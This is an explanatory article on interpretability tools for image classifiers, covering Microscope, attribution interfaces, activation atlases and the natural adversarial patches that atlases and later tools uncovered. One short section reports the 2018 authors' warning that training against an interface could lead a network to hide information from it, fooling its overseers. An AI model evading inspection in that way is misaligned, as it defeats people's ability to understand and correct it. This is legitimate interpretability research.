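Making an image for every unit of several networks can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. In April 2020, OpenAI launched Microscope, a website of images made in advance with Lucid, so researchers could look up a unit in seconds instead of waiting minutes for a new image. The announcement gives the number of networks as eight in one place and nine in another. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* also gives the total as nine, names AlexNet, InceptionV1 and ResNet v2 among them, and reports that the collection contains millions of images.

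Microscope covered every significant layer of these networks, often with hundreds of units per layer. According to InfoQ (2020), it showed optimized images, dataset examples and plots of how units responded to families of artificial images.

Each unit had its own web address, which made claims about it easier to check. OpenAI's example was the claim that unit 447 in mixed4c detects cars by combining a wheel detector (unit 373 in mixed4b) with a window detector (unit 237 in mixed4b). The links also made clear which copy of a network a researcher meant. The same unit number may correspond to a different feature in a separately trained copy, and OpenAI noted that five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation.

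OpenAI's announcement was still online in August 2026, but it is unclear whether Microscope itself still works. Others have built similar sites. One InceptionV1 microscope, with pages such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, shows each unit's optimized image beside the ten ImageNet images that activate the unit most strongly. Youngjin Shin's browser playground, also called *Feature Visualization*, covers more than 1,500 InceptionV1 units. The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* provides images made with Lucid and dataset examples for 2,560 neurons in a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text.

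## 2018: interfaces that combine feature visualization with attribution

An optimized image shows what a channel responds to, but not whether the channel affected the network's classification of a particular photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, by Olah, Satyanarayan and five co-authors, has interactive figures that let readers explore what InceptionV1 detects in a photograph and how each detection affects the class scores. One of the main examples is a photograph of a Labrador puppy and a kitten. Mordvintsev had built prototypes in 2015 that combined optimized images with a photograph's activations, and Olah generalized them and added attribution in early 2017.

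### Three ways to divide a layer

For one photograph, mixed4d outputs 528 channels at each of 14 × 14 positions, or 103,488 activations. In the cube of activations described earlier, each position's column has 528 cells and each channel's slice has 196.

Each way of dividing the activations has a drawback. The individual neurons hold all the information, but there are far too many to read. Summing a column hides which channels were active, and summing a slice hides where the channel was active.

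### Semantic dictionaries

A list of activations is hard to read because it identifies channels only by number. A semantic dictionary replaces each number with an image optimized to activate that channel, and sorts the images by activation. When the reader points to a position in the photograph, the figure shows the four strongest channels there. For the puppy, the images suggest features such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur.

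The team argued that labeling the channels with words would lose information. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ears are and in what surrounds them. Labeling them all "floppy ear" would hide those differences. Other patterns are familiar but have no short name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn patterns that people have no concept for. For a network that processes sound, the entries would be audio clips.

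Pictures avoid this loss, but readers still have to interpret them, often in words. The figure also leaves out the other 524 channels at each position, which may matter together even if each is weak.

A program can show a whole column at once by treating its 528 activations as a direction and optimizing one image for it. Doing this at every position produces a grid of small images that shows how the layer represents the photograph. The grid shows edges in early layers and ears, snouts and heads in later ones. The figure scales each image by the length of its activation vector, so the images are small where the layer detected little.

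*Activation Grids*, a notebook released with the article, makes 196 images of 48 by 48 pixels for mixed4d. If it optimized them independently, neighboring images could disagree, with one dog's snout facing left and the next facing right. The notebook therefore sorts the activation vectors into six overlapping groups and builds each image from two parts:

image *i* = 0.7 × own part + 0.5 × Σ (weight of *i* in group *j* × shared part *j*)

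The shared parts make similar vectors more likely to produce similar images, as in the aligned interpolations described earlier, so smooth transitions in the grid are weak evidence about the network. The notebook updates a random batch of 64 images at each step to save memory.

The objective is the dot product of the photograph's activation vector and the optimized image's activation vector. Maximizing it can exaggerate the strongest channel and leave out a weaker one, so the two vectors may have different proportions. For example, if the photograph gives (3, 1), an image that gives (10, 0) scores 30, while one that gives (6, 2) scores only 20.

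### Activation times gradient

To estimate how much a neuron contributed to a class, the team multiplied its activation *a* by the gradient of the class's logit *s*:

attribution = *a* × ∂*s*/∂*a*

Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions, with the dog on the left and the cat on the right. The attributions to "Labrador retriever" might be:

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient of the logit | Attribution |
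|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear, left | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Floppy ear, right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cat fur, left | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Cat fur, right | 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

Adding these up by position gives 2.0 for the left and −0.7 for the right. Adding them up by channel gives 2.5 for floppy ears and −1.2 for cat fur. An inactive neuron always gets zero, even if activating it would change the logit.

For mixed4d the result is only an approximation, because three more blocks and a max pooling layer lie between it and the logits.

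Max pooling also makes the attributions noisy, because only the largest activation in each window receives any gradient. For attribution by position, the team instead divided the gradient among the activations in proportion to their size. For a window containing 1, 1, 5 and 6, the ordinary gradient gives the activations shares of 0, 0, 0 and 1, while the proportional rule gives them about 0.08, 0.08, 0.38 and 0.46.

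A PyTorch forum post, *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, includes code for such a rule. The code replaces the maximum with the sum of the squared activations divided by the sum of their absolute values, then uses the gradient of that quotient. For the same window, this gives about −0.22, −0.22, 0.40 and 0.55, so the result is only roughly proportional. The person who posted the code also found that it was slow and ran short of memory.

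The team's other correction removed the checkerboard patterns that come from unevenly overlapping windows.

These corrections make the maps easier to read, but they replace the network's true gradient with a different one, so a smoother map may not show more accurately what the network computed.

### Attribution by position, by channel and between layers

Attribution was usually displayed as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the output for one class. Olah and Satyanarayan objected that a single pixel means little apart from its neighbors, is far from a concept like "Labrador retriever", and changes value with brightness and contrast. They proposed asking whether a floppy ear detected at a given position affected the output, instead of whether a pixel's color did.

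For attribution by position, their program computes how much each position in a hidden layer contributed to each of the 1,000 classes. It then compresses each position's 1,000 numbers to a few and displays them as a color over the grid of optimized images. When the reader points to a position, the figure lists the classes that position supported most.

A program can also compute attribution between hidden layers by using the activation of a later unit in place of the logit. For example, a reader can start from a unit in a late layer that responds to an ear and look for the positions in an earlier layer that contributed to its activation.

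Channel attribution instead sums each channel's contribution over all positions. For the puppy, channels that detect floppy ears raise the scores for "Labrador retriever" and "beagle", according to Olah and Satyanarayan's announcement. Pointing to a channel overlays the photograph with a heat map of where the channel was active. Clicking on the channel shows the earlier channels that contributed to it and the later ones it supports.

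These figures estimate how much the network's ear detectors affected its decision about just one photograph. The 2019 activation atlases addressed this limitation by averaging activations over many images.

### Grouping neurons by matrix factorization

The figures so far show either what mattered or where, and they still involve hundreds of channels. To show both in a short list, the team used non-negative matrix factorization to find channels that were active together at the same positions. This method approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers.

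The program first flattens the cube for mixed4d into a table *A* with 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. With six groups, it then searches for two tables that minimize the squared error of:

*A* ≈ *UV*

*U* has 196 rows and 6 columns and gives the strength of each group at each position. *V* has 6 rows and 528 columns and gives the mixture of channels in each group. Together they contain 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488. The reader sees only six groups, each with one map and one optimized image.

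Suppose a layer has three channels and the activation vectors at three positions are (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Two groups reproduce them exactly. One has the mixture (2, 1, 0) and strengths of 1, 2 and 0 at the three positions. The other has the mixture (0, 0, 3) and strengths of 0, 0 and 1.

The groups must be recomputed for each photograph because they are chosen to fit its activations. If another photograph produced the vector (0, 1, 0), no combination of these two groups would reproduce it, since the first always includes twice as much of channel 1 as of channel 2. Six groups that summarize a puppy and a kitten will miss most of what the layer detects in a picture of flowers. A group in one photograph therefore may not correspond to a group in another.

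Google's code multiplies each group's activations by the gradient to obtain its attribution. For the photograph of the puppy and kitten, with the groups ordered from left to right, it gives:

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |

Groups 1 and 2 account for most of the evidence for the dog. Groups 5 and 6 support the cat and count against the dog. Group 4 supports both almost equally.

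ReLU never outputs a negative number, so non-negative groups suit these activations. The team acknowledged that the constraint makes the approximation less efficient, but in their experience it produced more independent and meaningful groups.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) later measured part of this tradeoff in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. They factorized a late layer of three newer classifiers, using about 16,000 images for each of ten classes. For ResNet-50, the relative error was 0.57 with non-negative factorization and 0.54 with principal component analysis, which allows negative numbers. The non-negative groups changed much less across different subsets of the images, with an instability score of 0.14, against 0.38 for principal component analysis. The result supports the choice of method, but the groups described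 whole classes, so it doesn't show how stable they are for a single photograph.

The program can also factorize the gradient or the attributions instead of the activations. Groups fitted to the activations summarize what the network detected, those fitted to the gradient summarize what would change its output, and those fitted to the attributions summarize what produced its output.

Comparing several layers requires groups in one layer that combine naturally into those of the next. The team's solution splits each activation in proportion to the absolute values of its attributions to the later groups. If an activation of 6 has attributions of 2 and −1 to two later groups, the program splits it into 4 and 2 before factorizing. The team was not confident that this was the best method and expected others to replace it.

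### A grammar for designing interfaces

The team described all these figures with one scheme, which they called a grammar. In this grammar, the substrate is the set of layers on display and how the program divides them. The content is what the figure shows about the substrate, such as activations or attributions. The style is how the figure presents the content, for example as optimized images or an ordinary heat map. Operations transform the content, for instance by filtering it or projecting it onto another substrate.

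| Figure | Substrate | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | Neurons at one position | Activations | Optimized images |
| Activation grid | Positions | Activations | Optimized images |
| Attribution by position | Positions in several layers | Attributions | Colored map |
| Attribution by channel | Channels in several layers | Attributions | Optimized images and heat maps |
| Neuron groups | Groups from the factorization | Activations and attributions | Optimized images and colored maps |

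The figure that compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat" combines several of these parts. It shows the channels of mixed4d as optimized images and filters them by their attribution to the two classes. When the reader points to a channel, the figure projects that channel's activations onto the photograph.

The grammar also suggests figures that nobody had built. Koh and Liang had developed a way to estimate which training examples influenced a network's output. With training examples as a substrate, a figure could show which ones had caused the floppy-ear channels to respond to ears, or to support "Labrador retriever".

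The grammar lists possible designs but does not predict which ones help people. The team called their interfaces speculative, and the article reports no user experiments.

### Whether a channel keeps one meaning

A semantic dictionary shows the same image for a channel regardless of which photograph the network is given. Unit 55 in mixed4e responds to both cats and cars, so the dictionary might display a cat when a car activates the unit.

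Olah and Satyanarayan trusted the images because of three checks from the 2017 work. They had made the images without a learned prior, examined photographs that activated the units to different degrees, and used the diversity term to look for other patterns. Many units passed these checks, but many others had no clear meaning. For these, they suggested showing several varied images or replacing the channels with directions that separate the meanings better. They also argued that an imperfect detector can be useful and that its mistakes can be informative.

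The heat map helps readers catch some obvious mismatches, such as when the dictionary shows a cat but the channel is active on a car's hood. Mismatches are much harder to notice when the two meanings look alike, or when the reader cannot tell what the optimized image depicts. The three checks were done on InceptionV1, whose units the team already considered unusually meaningful, so they provide little evidence about other networks.

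### Whether attribution can be trusted

Attribution has a more basic problem, because an output can depend on a combination of inputs in a way that no division of credit captures. For example, suppose a unit adds two activations, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. If both activations are 1, the output is 1. Each gradient is also 1, so activation times gradient gives each input a contribution of 1, and the total of 2 exceeds the output. If the activations rise from zero to 1 one after the other, the output changes only during the second rise. The activation that rises last gets all the credit, so the attribution depends on the path.

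The team replied that this matters little between adjacent layers, where the relationship is almost linear. Across longer distances, they had found attribution to the output much more consistent from high-level features than from pixels. The argument is stronger for mixed5b, where activation times gradient is exact apart from the bias because the network computes each logit as a weighted sum of the averaged channels. Fel and colleagues proved that, for concepts extracted from the next-to-last layer, activation times gradient is among the methods with the best possible scores on three measures of faithfulness.

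Seven months after the article appeared, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers, block by block, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back, hardly changed, so they couldn't explain what the network had learned. Plain gradients passed the test.

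With input times gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which already contains the bird. But the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost immediately.

The 2018 interfaces use hidden activations in place of the input when computing attribution, so a map of attribution by position could look plausible merely because the activations outline the dog. The signs of the attributions and the comparison between classes are better evidence than the map's shape, and the interfaces do show which classes each position supports.

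Passing such a test doesn't prove a method is right. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation also passes when the test uses specially designed tasks with several objects in each image. The authors concluded that the choice of task can distort the result, and that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

The choice of layer also affects how well an attribution method appears to perform. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) arranged photographs in 2 × 2 grids and gave each photograph its own classifier output, which the other three could not influence, so any attribution to those three was wrong. Differences between some methods nearly vanished when they were applied at the same layer. The researchers also noted that attribution from a late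 layer is easier because it only has to explain the last part of the network. This may partly account for the consistency that Olah and Satyanarayan observed.

Integrated gradients is a common remedy for wrong totals. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, often zero, to the actual values. In the example with two activations, each gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so each activation gets 0.5 and the total is correct.

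Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a method whose attributions add up correctly can still be unreliable for predicting the effect of changing a feature. Their theorem covers methods whose attributions always sum to the change in output from the baseline, and which handle each additive part of a model separately. For sufficiently flexible models, users of such a method cannot in general do better than guessing whether changing a feature would raise or lower the output.

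For example, suppose an output equals an activation up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the activation is 3, integrated gradients assigns it a contribution of 1, although raising it further would not change the output. The plain gradient is 0, which is correct for small changes but does not show that removing the activation would reduce the output to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

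Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, ran this kind of test on hidden channels. They estimated each channel's contribution to the top logit in ResNet-50 for 50,000 images. Their standard method was integrated gradients with ten steps, because activation times gradient tends to be noisy. A sparse autoencoder then found sets of channels that contributed together. Removing a few channels selected this way sharply reduced accuracy for the class "black widow" but hardly affected other classes. Across the 1,000 classes, this method required removing fewer channels than selecting them by activation.

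This supports the 2018 article's central idea, that attribution reveals something activations alone do not, but it supports the article's simple formula less strongly. Melander and colleagues also found that in early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too. A channel with contributions adding up to 5 at some positions and −4.8 at others would total only 0.2, so a figure that ranks channels by their totals would hide it.

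### Training a model to look right

The article also considers using such interfaces to change a network. People could judge how a model reaches its decisions as well as the decisions themselves, which might expose a bias that rarely shows in the outputs. Nearly all the techniques are differentiable, so a program could train the network directly on what the interface displays.

Olah and Satyanarayan warned that this could lead to "the model fooling us". If training penalizes a channel for contributing to a decision, the network might stop using the information, or it might move it to channels where the interface does not reveal it, and both outcomes would look like success. So an interface that works well for studying a finished network can become unreliable once training optimizes against it.

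### Later interfaces with the same parts

Fel and colleagues built Lens, a website that combines groups and attribution for all ImageNet classes. It sorts the images of a class by the features that mattered most for each image. For espresso, the features include foam, latte art and the handle of the cup. Because the groups apply to a whole class, users can compare images in a way the 2018 groups did not allow.

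For language models, written descriptions have largely replaced optimized images. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of language models, pairs feature numbers with written descriptions. One page covers feature 8071 in a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, trained on part of the small language model GPT-2. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, described the feature as "terms related to Blu-ray releases and their features". The page also lists similar features. It has the structure of a semantic dictionary, but uses the kind of verbal label that the 2018 team had tried to avoid.

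Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* uses attribution graphs, which are a counterpart to attribution between hidden layers. The researchers replaced parts of an 18-layer language model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, and built tools for viewing and testing the resulting graphs. A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because the replacement only approximates the original model, a graph that is accurate for the replacement can still be wrong about the original.

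## 2019: activation atlases and the classifier errors they revealed

The 2018 interfaces explained one photograph at a time, so learning what a whole layer can represent would have meant going through thousands of photographs. An activation atlas fits a layer onto one page, as a map of small optimized images arranged so that similar activations lie close together. Carter and colleagues introduced it in the Distill article *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases, a technique for visualizing AI decision-making* quotes Olah as wanting to "zoom out and see the broader picture".

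The network rarely uses a channel on its own, so a catalog with one optimized image per channel would also cover a layer but would miss the common combinations of channels. Carter and colleagues wanted to show these combinations, which they compared to words, with channels as the letters. They built on a 2014 technique by Andrej Karpathy, who had arranged photographs on a plane according to their activations in a network. Viewers of his maps had to guess what neighboring photographs had in common. The atlas replaces the photographs with images optimized to reproduce the activations.

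### Building an atlas

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a million random ImageNet training images through InceptionV1. From each one, record the activation vector at one random position in the chosen layer, avoiding the edges. For mixed4c, this gives a million vectors of 512 numbers.
2. Assign each vector a point on a plane with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
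3. Lay a grid over the plane and average all the vectors in each cell.
4. Optimize an image for each average and draw it in its cell. The image can be larger where more vectors fell into the cell.
5. Label the cell with the class that its vectors support most on average, using the activation-times-gradient formula from 2018.

The labels are least reliable in early layers. A texture alone is weak evidence for any class, so the average attributions are small and the top class is fairly arbitrary.

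Averaging the vectors in a cell can give a vector that no patch of any photograph produced. For example, if a cell contains (4, 0) and (0, 4), its average is (2, 2). The resulting image could show a mixture that the network never encounters.

For the fourth step, Carter and colleagues multiplied the 2018 objective, the dot product of the target vector *v* and the optimized image's activation vector *h*, by a power of the cosine similarity between them:

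(*h* · *v*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)ⁿ

Suppose the target is *v* = (1, 0), and compare an image that produces *h* = (2, 0) with one that produces *h* = (2, 4):

| Objective | *h* = (2, 0) | *h* = (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product alone (n = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| n = 1 | 2 | 0.89 |
| n = 2 | 2 | 0.40 |

The dot product is 2 for both images, even though the second activates an unrelated channel twice as strongly as the intended one. The cosine similarity is 1 for the first image and 0.45 for the second, so the first scores higher under the new objective.

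The cosine factor also counteracts the exaggeration of the strongest channel. In the earlier example with the target (3, 1), the dot product favored (10, 0) over (6, 2), although (6, 2) has the same proportions as the target. A small power of the cosine only narrows the gap between their scores, but n = 8 reverses the order, with 19.7 for (10, 0) and 20 for (6, 2).

The team also found that whitening the activation space could improve the images, though they did not fully understand why. An atlas took between several minutes and several hours to make, and 100,000 vectors were often enough.

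### What the atlases show

In the atlas of mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, the top left shows animal heads with eyes, fur and noses that could belong to many mammals. Fur and backs appear below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground. Farther down, the images show only ground, which gradually turns into beaches and open water. Other parts of the map show text, people, and fruit arranged mostly by color.

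Some labels show what the network uses as evidence. Cells that show only water have labels such as "starfish" and "sea lion". ImageNet has very few classes for people, so the cells that show people have labels for things they use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". The people have nearly the same skin color, and the team suspected that this reflected the training photographs.

The atlases show more specific features in later layers. Google's post, also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, follows the class "cabbage" through three layers. The images that support the class are generic textures in mixed3b, leaves of no particular plant in mixed4c, and leaves curled into balls in mixed5b. Similarly, mixed4a has one vague area for mammals, while mixed4b has separate areas for animals and people, with some fruit and other food between them.

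For the class "sandbar", sand and water occupy separate areas of the atlas at layer mixed4c, and both support the class. At the later layer mixed5b, a single image contains both sand and water. Like the optimized images of 2017, this suggests but does not prove that later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones.

For "fireboat", the program makes each image more opaque the more it contributes to the class. In mixed4d, the visible areas show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network needs the backgrounds to tell the two classes apart, with water indicating a fireboat and buildings a streetcar. Carter and colleagues noted that they had picked these examples by hand.

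### Class atlases

To study one class, the team also built atlases from only the activations relevant to it. They arranged these activations with t-SNE, an older method with the same purpose as UMAP, because it generally gave better results. They suspected this was because the data was sparser.

They selected the activations in two ways. Filtering by rank keeps an activation only if it supports the chosen class more than any other. Filtering by magnitude keeps activations that contribute strongly to the class, even if they support another class more. Suppose two activations in photographs of snorkelers have these attributions, and the magnitude filter requires at least 1:

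| Activation | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class | Kept by rank | Kept by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.4 | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Fish | 1.5 | 3.0 | No | Yes |

Filtering by rank includes weak background evidence but misses correlations such as fish near snorkelers. In the article, the "snorkel" atlas filtered by rank shows ocean, underwater scenes and colorful masks. Class atlases also show typical surroundings. According to Google's post, the "ibex" atlas contains rocky hillsides as well as horns and brown fur.

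### Three errors found by comparing classes

To compare two similar classes, Carter and colleagues placed each activation horizontally by the difference between its attributions to the two classes. They used t-SNE to group similar activations vertically. Images near the left or right edge therefore show what favors one class over the other.

In the comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the snorkel side showed clear tubes and birdlike creatures, while the scuba side showed sharklike creatures and something round, shiny and metallic. The metallic activation also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The team concluded that the network was probably using its locomotive detectors to recognize divers' air tanks. To test this, they pasted a picture resembling the metallic object into a photograph of a snorkeler, and the classification changed to "scuba diver".

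In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", the shark side showed something like a baseball. The activation there supported several kinds of ball, "baseball" most of all. One detector might respond to both baseballs and sharks, since a baseball has red stitching on white leather and an open shark's mouth has white teeth against pink. When the team pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class became "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

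In the atlas comparing "frying pan" and "wok", noodles appeared on the wok side. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the score for the original class less than the other patches had, which was consistent with the noodles' position closer to the center of the atlas.

These errors seem to have two causes. The first is visual similarity. Air tanks look like locomotives, and teeth look like stitching. Carter and colleagues called a detector that responds to both things in such a pair a "multi-use" feature. The second is correlation in the training data. Noodles look nothing like a wok, but the team suspected that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* describes the noodles as especially interesting because they are correlated with the right answer without being part of it, and compares this with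 errors of fairness and bias. More photographs of noodles in frying pans would probably weaken the second kind of error, but it is less clear that more data would stop the network from using one detector for two things that look alike.

### The test on 1,000 images per class

Three successful examples could have been luck, so Schubert ran a larger test. For each comparison, the team chose ten patches, including the one they had already tried, and pasted them into 1,000 training images of the original class. About 2 in 5 images changed to the target class. The rate rose to about 1 in 2 when the program used the best of the four corners and the most effective size. A patch might also work just by covering evidence for the original class, so the team compared each one with a patch of random noise.

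OpenAI reported success rates of 45% for the noodle patch and up to 93% for some patches that exploited shared detectors. The higher figure is generous because each patch got several attempts at each image. All the test images came from the training set, so the classifier's errors cannot be due to unfamiliar photographs.

Adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale changes the network's label to shark. This is good evidence that something about baseballs raises the network's score for sharks, but it does not show that the network recognizes real sharks by their mouths. Researchers could check this by switching off the detector and measuring whether photographs of sharks get a lower shark score.

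Carter and colleagues acknowledged the attack's limits. Many class comparisons revealed no usable patch, many images in the atlases had no effect when pasted in, and the team had tested only one network. Adversarial patches, which a program optimizes to force a chosen label, work far more reliably. The team valued their own patches because people had designed them from an understanding of the model. They expected a systematic search to need another method.

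### Limits of the atlas

An atlas contains only activations that its sample of photographs produced, so it has no cell for anything the network has learned that never occurs in the sample. This dependence could also be useful, because an atlas built from an unknown set of images would summarize what they contain.

Each activation is a mixture of a few hundred channels, and the number of possible mixtures is enormous. An atlas shows mixtures that occur, but not their components or what a new combination would look like. For example, a cell with striped fur does not show whether the layer represents stripes and fur separately.

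Each layer gets its own layout, so the same feature can appear in unrelated places on two maps. Atlases of two slightly different networks are equally hard to compare. The team thought this was one reason atlases could not yet help researchers improve their models.

UMAP and t-SNE can also give different maps of the same data, as can different settings of either method. If the grid cells are too large, averaging can hide important features. Carter and colleagues tried grouping the vectors with clustering algorithms instead of a grid, which would guarantee that the vectors in each group are close together in the original space. They judged the resulting images worse and harder to interpret, and the grid also made zooming easier.

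### How far a flat layout can be trusted

The layout raises a more general problem, which researchers have mostly studied with other kinds of data. For each point *i*, t-SNE converts the distances *d* to all other points into shares that add up to 1:

share of *j* = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

The program adjusts σᵢ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbors. It uses a different formula to compute similarities between the points on the plane, and moves those points until the two sets of similarities match as closely as possible.

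Bergam, Snoeck and Verma showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) that very different data can lead to the same plot. Suppose a point has two neighbors at distances of 1 and 2, and σ² is 0.5. The squared distances are 1 and 4, and the shares are 0.95 and 0.05. Adding 100 to both squared distances multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, which cancels, so the shares stay the same. But the distances are now 10.05 and 10.20, so the second neighbor is only slightly farther away than the first, instead of twice as far.

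Bergam and colleagues used this property to prove that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could also come from data with arbitrarily weak ones. They also proved that t-SNE cannot draw one point far away from all the others, however extreme an outlier it is. These proofs apply to the class atlases, which used t-SNE, but not directly to the UMAP maps of whole layers.

The evidence on UMAP comes mainly from biology, where researchers use the same programs to sort cells by gene activity. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors in the original data with its 30 nearest in the plot. The average dissimilarity was consistently above 0.7, a level at which the two sets share only about 14 of their 30 cells. They concluded that such plots do more harm than good, even for exploring data.

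Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agreed that the plots distort distances but rejected that conclusion. In their tests, the plots kept fewer than 40% of each cell's ten nearest neighbors. Yet classifying a cell by its neighbors in the plot gave the right cell type more than 90% of the time, because the new neighbors were usually of the same type. They recommended using the plots to form hypotheses and then checking these in the original data.

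If activations behave like the gene data, most cells in an atlas average similar vectors, so the individual images are fairly trustworthy. The distances and gaps between regions are not trustworthy. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) say that reading meaning into them is a common mistake.

Paths across a map may also be unreliable. Carter and colleagues traced one from a single person to a crowd and another from water over a beach to rocky cliffs, but acknowledged that they did not know how these paths ran through the original activation space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) lists paths that do not exist in the data among the known artifacts of both programs.

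*On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises testing any insight from a UMAP plot by experiment. The pasted-baseball experiment was such a test. It measured the network's output directly, so its result does not depend on the layout's accuracy.

### Automated searches for natural patches

Later researchers took up the systematic search that the atlas team had left open. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used an image generator to produce patches that made a classifier mistake one class for another. The generator gave the patches recognizable content, which ordinary adversarial patches lack. The patches that made the network mistake bees for flies contained colored circles, so the researchers pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

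A person still had to interpret the circles and think of a traffic light. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated that step too. Their program, SNAFUE, first generates ten synthetic patches for a pair of classes. It then searches 265,457 natural images for the 300 whose late-layer activations are most similar to those of the synthetic patches, leaving out images that the network associates with the target class. It pastes these 300 into 50 photographs and keeps the ten most effective.

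With this program, Casper and colleagues found working patches for all nine earlier examples they knew of, including the three from the atlas article. They then tried 5,000 pairs of classes that the network, a ResNet-18, tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 patches selected, 6.9% changed at least half of the photographs to the target class, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from pictures of the target class. Among the errors they found, patches showing cats led the network to classify envelopes as cartons, and patches showing young children led it to classify tandem bicycles as tricycles.

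The method did much worse when the classes were dissimilar. The researchers tried to make the classifier label ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related objects, and only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs. The atlas team had compared classes that are easy to confuse, such as whales and sharks, which probably helped their patches too.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 known faults in a classifier, such as labeling any picture that contains a fork as a cicada, and compared tools for finding the faults. Of the seven earlier methods, the 2021 patches performed best on average, ahead of several versions of feature visualization.

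Another approach starts from neurons with several meanings, like the detector for teeth and stitching. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, described each neuron's effect on CLIP's output as a combination of words. If the description of a neuron that supports "deer" also includes an unrelated word, adding the object it names to a picture of a dog might make CLIP label the picture "deer". They had a language model describe scenes containing such objects and an image generator draw them. On average, CLIP chose "deer" over "dog" for 22.7 of 100 generated dog pictures, compared with 0.3 when they picked the neurons at random. For four other pairs of classes, CLIP chose the wrong class for between 5 and 8 of 100 pictures.

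### Maps of learned features in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently looked for the same kinds of error among features that sparse autoencoders and similar networks extract. They usually display these features with photographs instead of optimized images. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes one such feature in Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects in pictures. The feature responded to hands, and the network sometimes reported a knife or a cell phone in a hand that held neither.

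The closest recent counterpart to an atlas is the feature graph in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026), a study of vision transformers. The study uses a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate part of a model's computation using a small number of active features. The transcoder's weights connect features in different layers, forming a graph that spans the whole model. Because the raw weights can be large between features that rarely occur together, Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by how often both features are active at once.

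This graph provides links between layers and a way to compare models, both of which the atlases lacked. The strongest connections were between late layers in CLIP and between early and middle layers in DINO, a model trained on images without labels.

The graph also helps to find misleading cues automatically. The program searches for features that are strongly connected to a class but rarely active in a varied set of pictures of that class. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the cues it found included graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Like the noodles, these merely tend to appear with the object.

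Chen and colleagues tested the connections by replacing the ten most strongly connected features for a class with their average values. Across 50 classes, this lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%, while replacing random features in the same way did not lower it. They also switched off background features in a CLIP-based bird classifier. Its accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, and its accuracy on landbirds fell from 98% to 95%. The graph does not fully capture causes. It represents the transformer's attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, only indirectly, and people still have to interpret the features.

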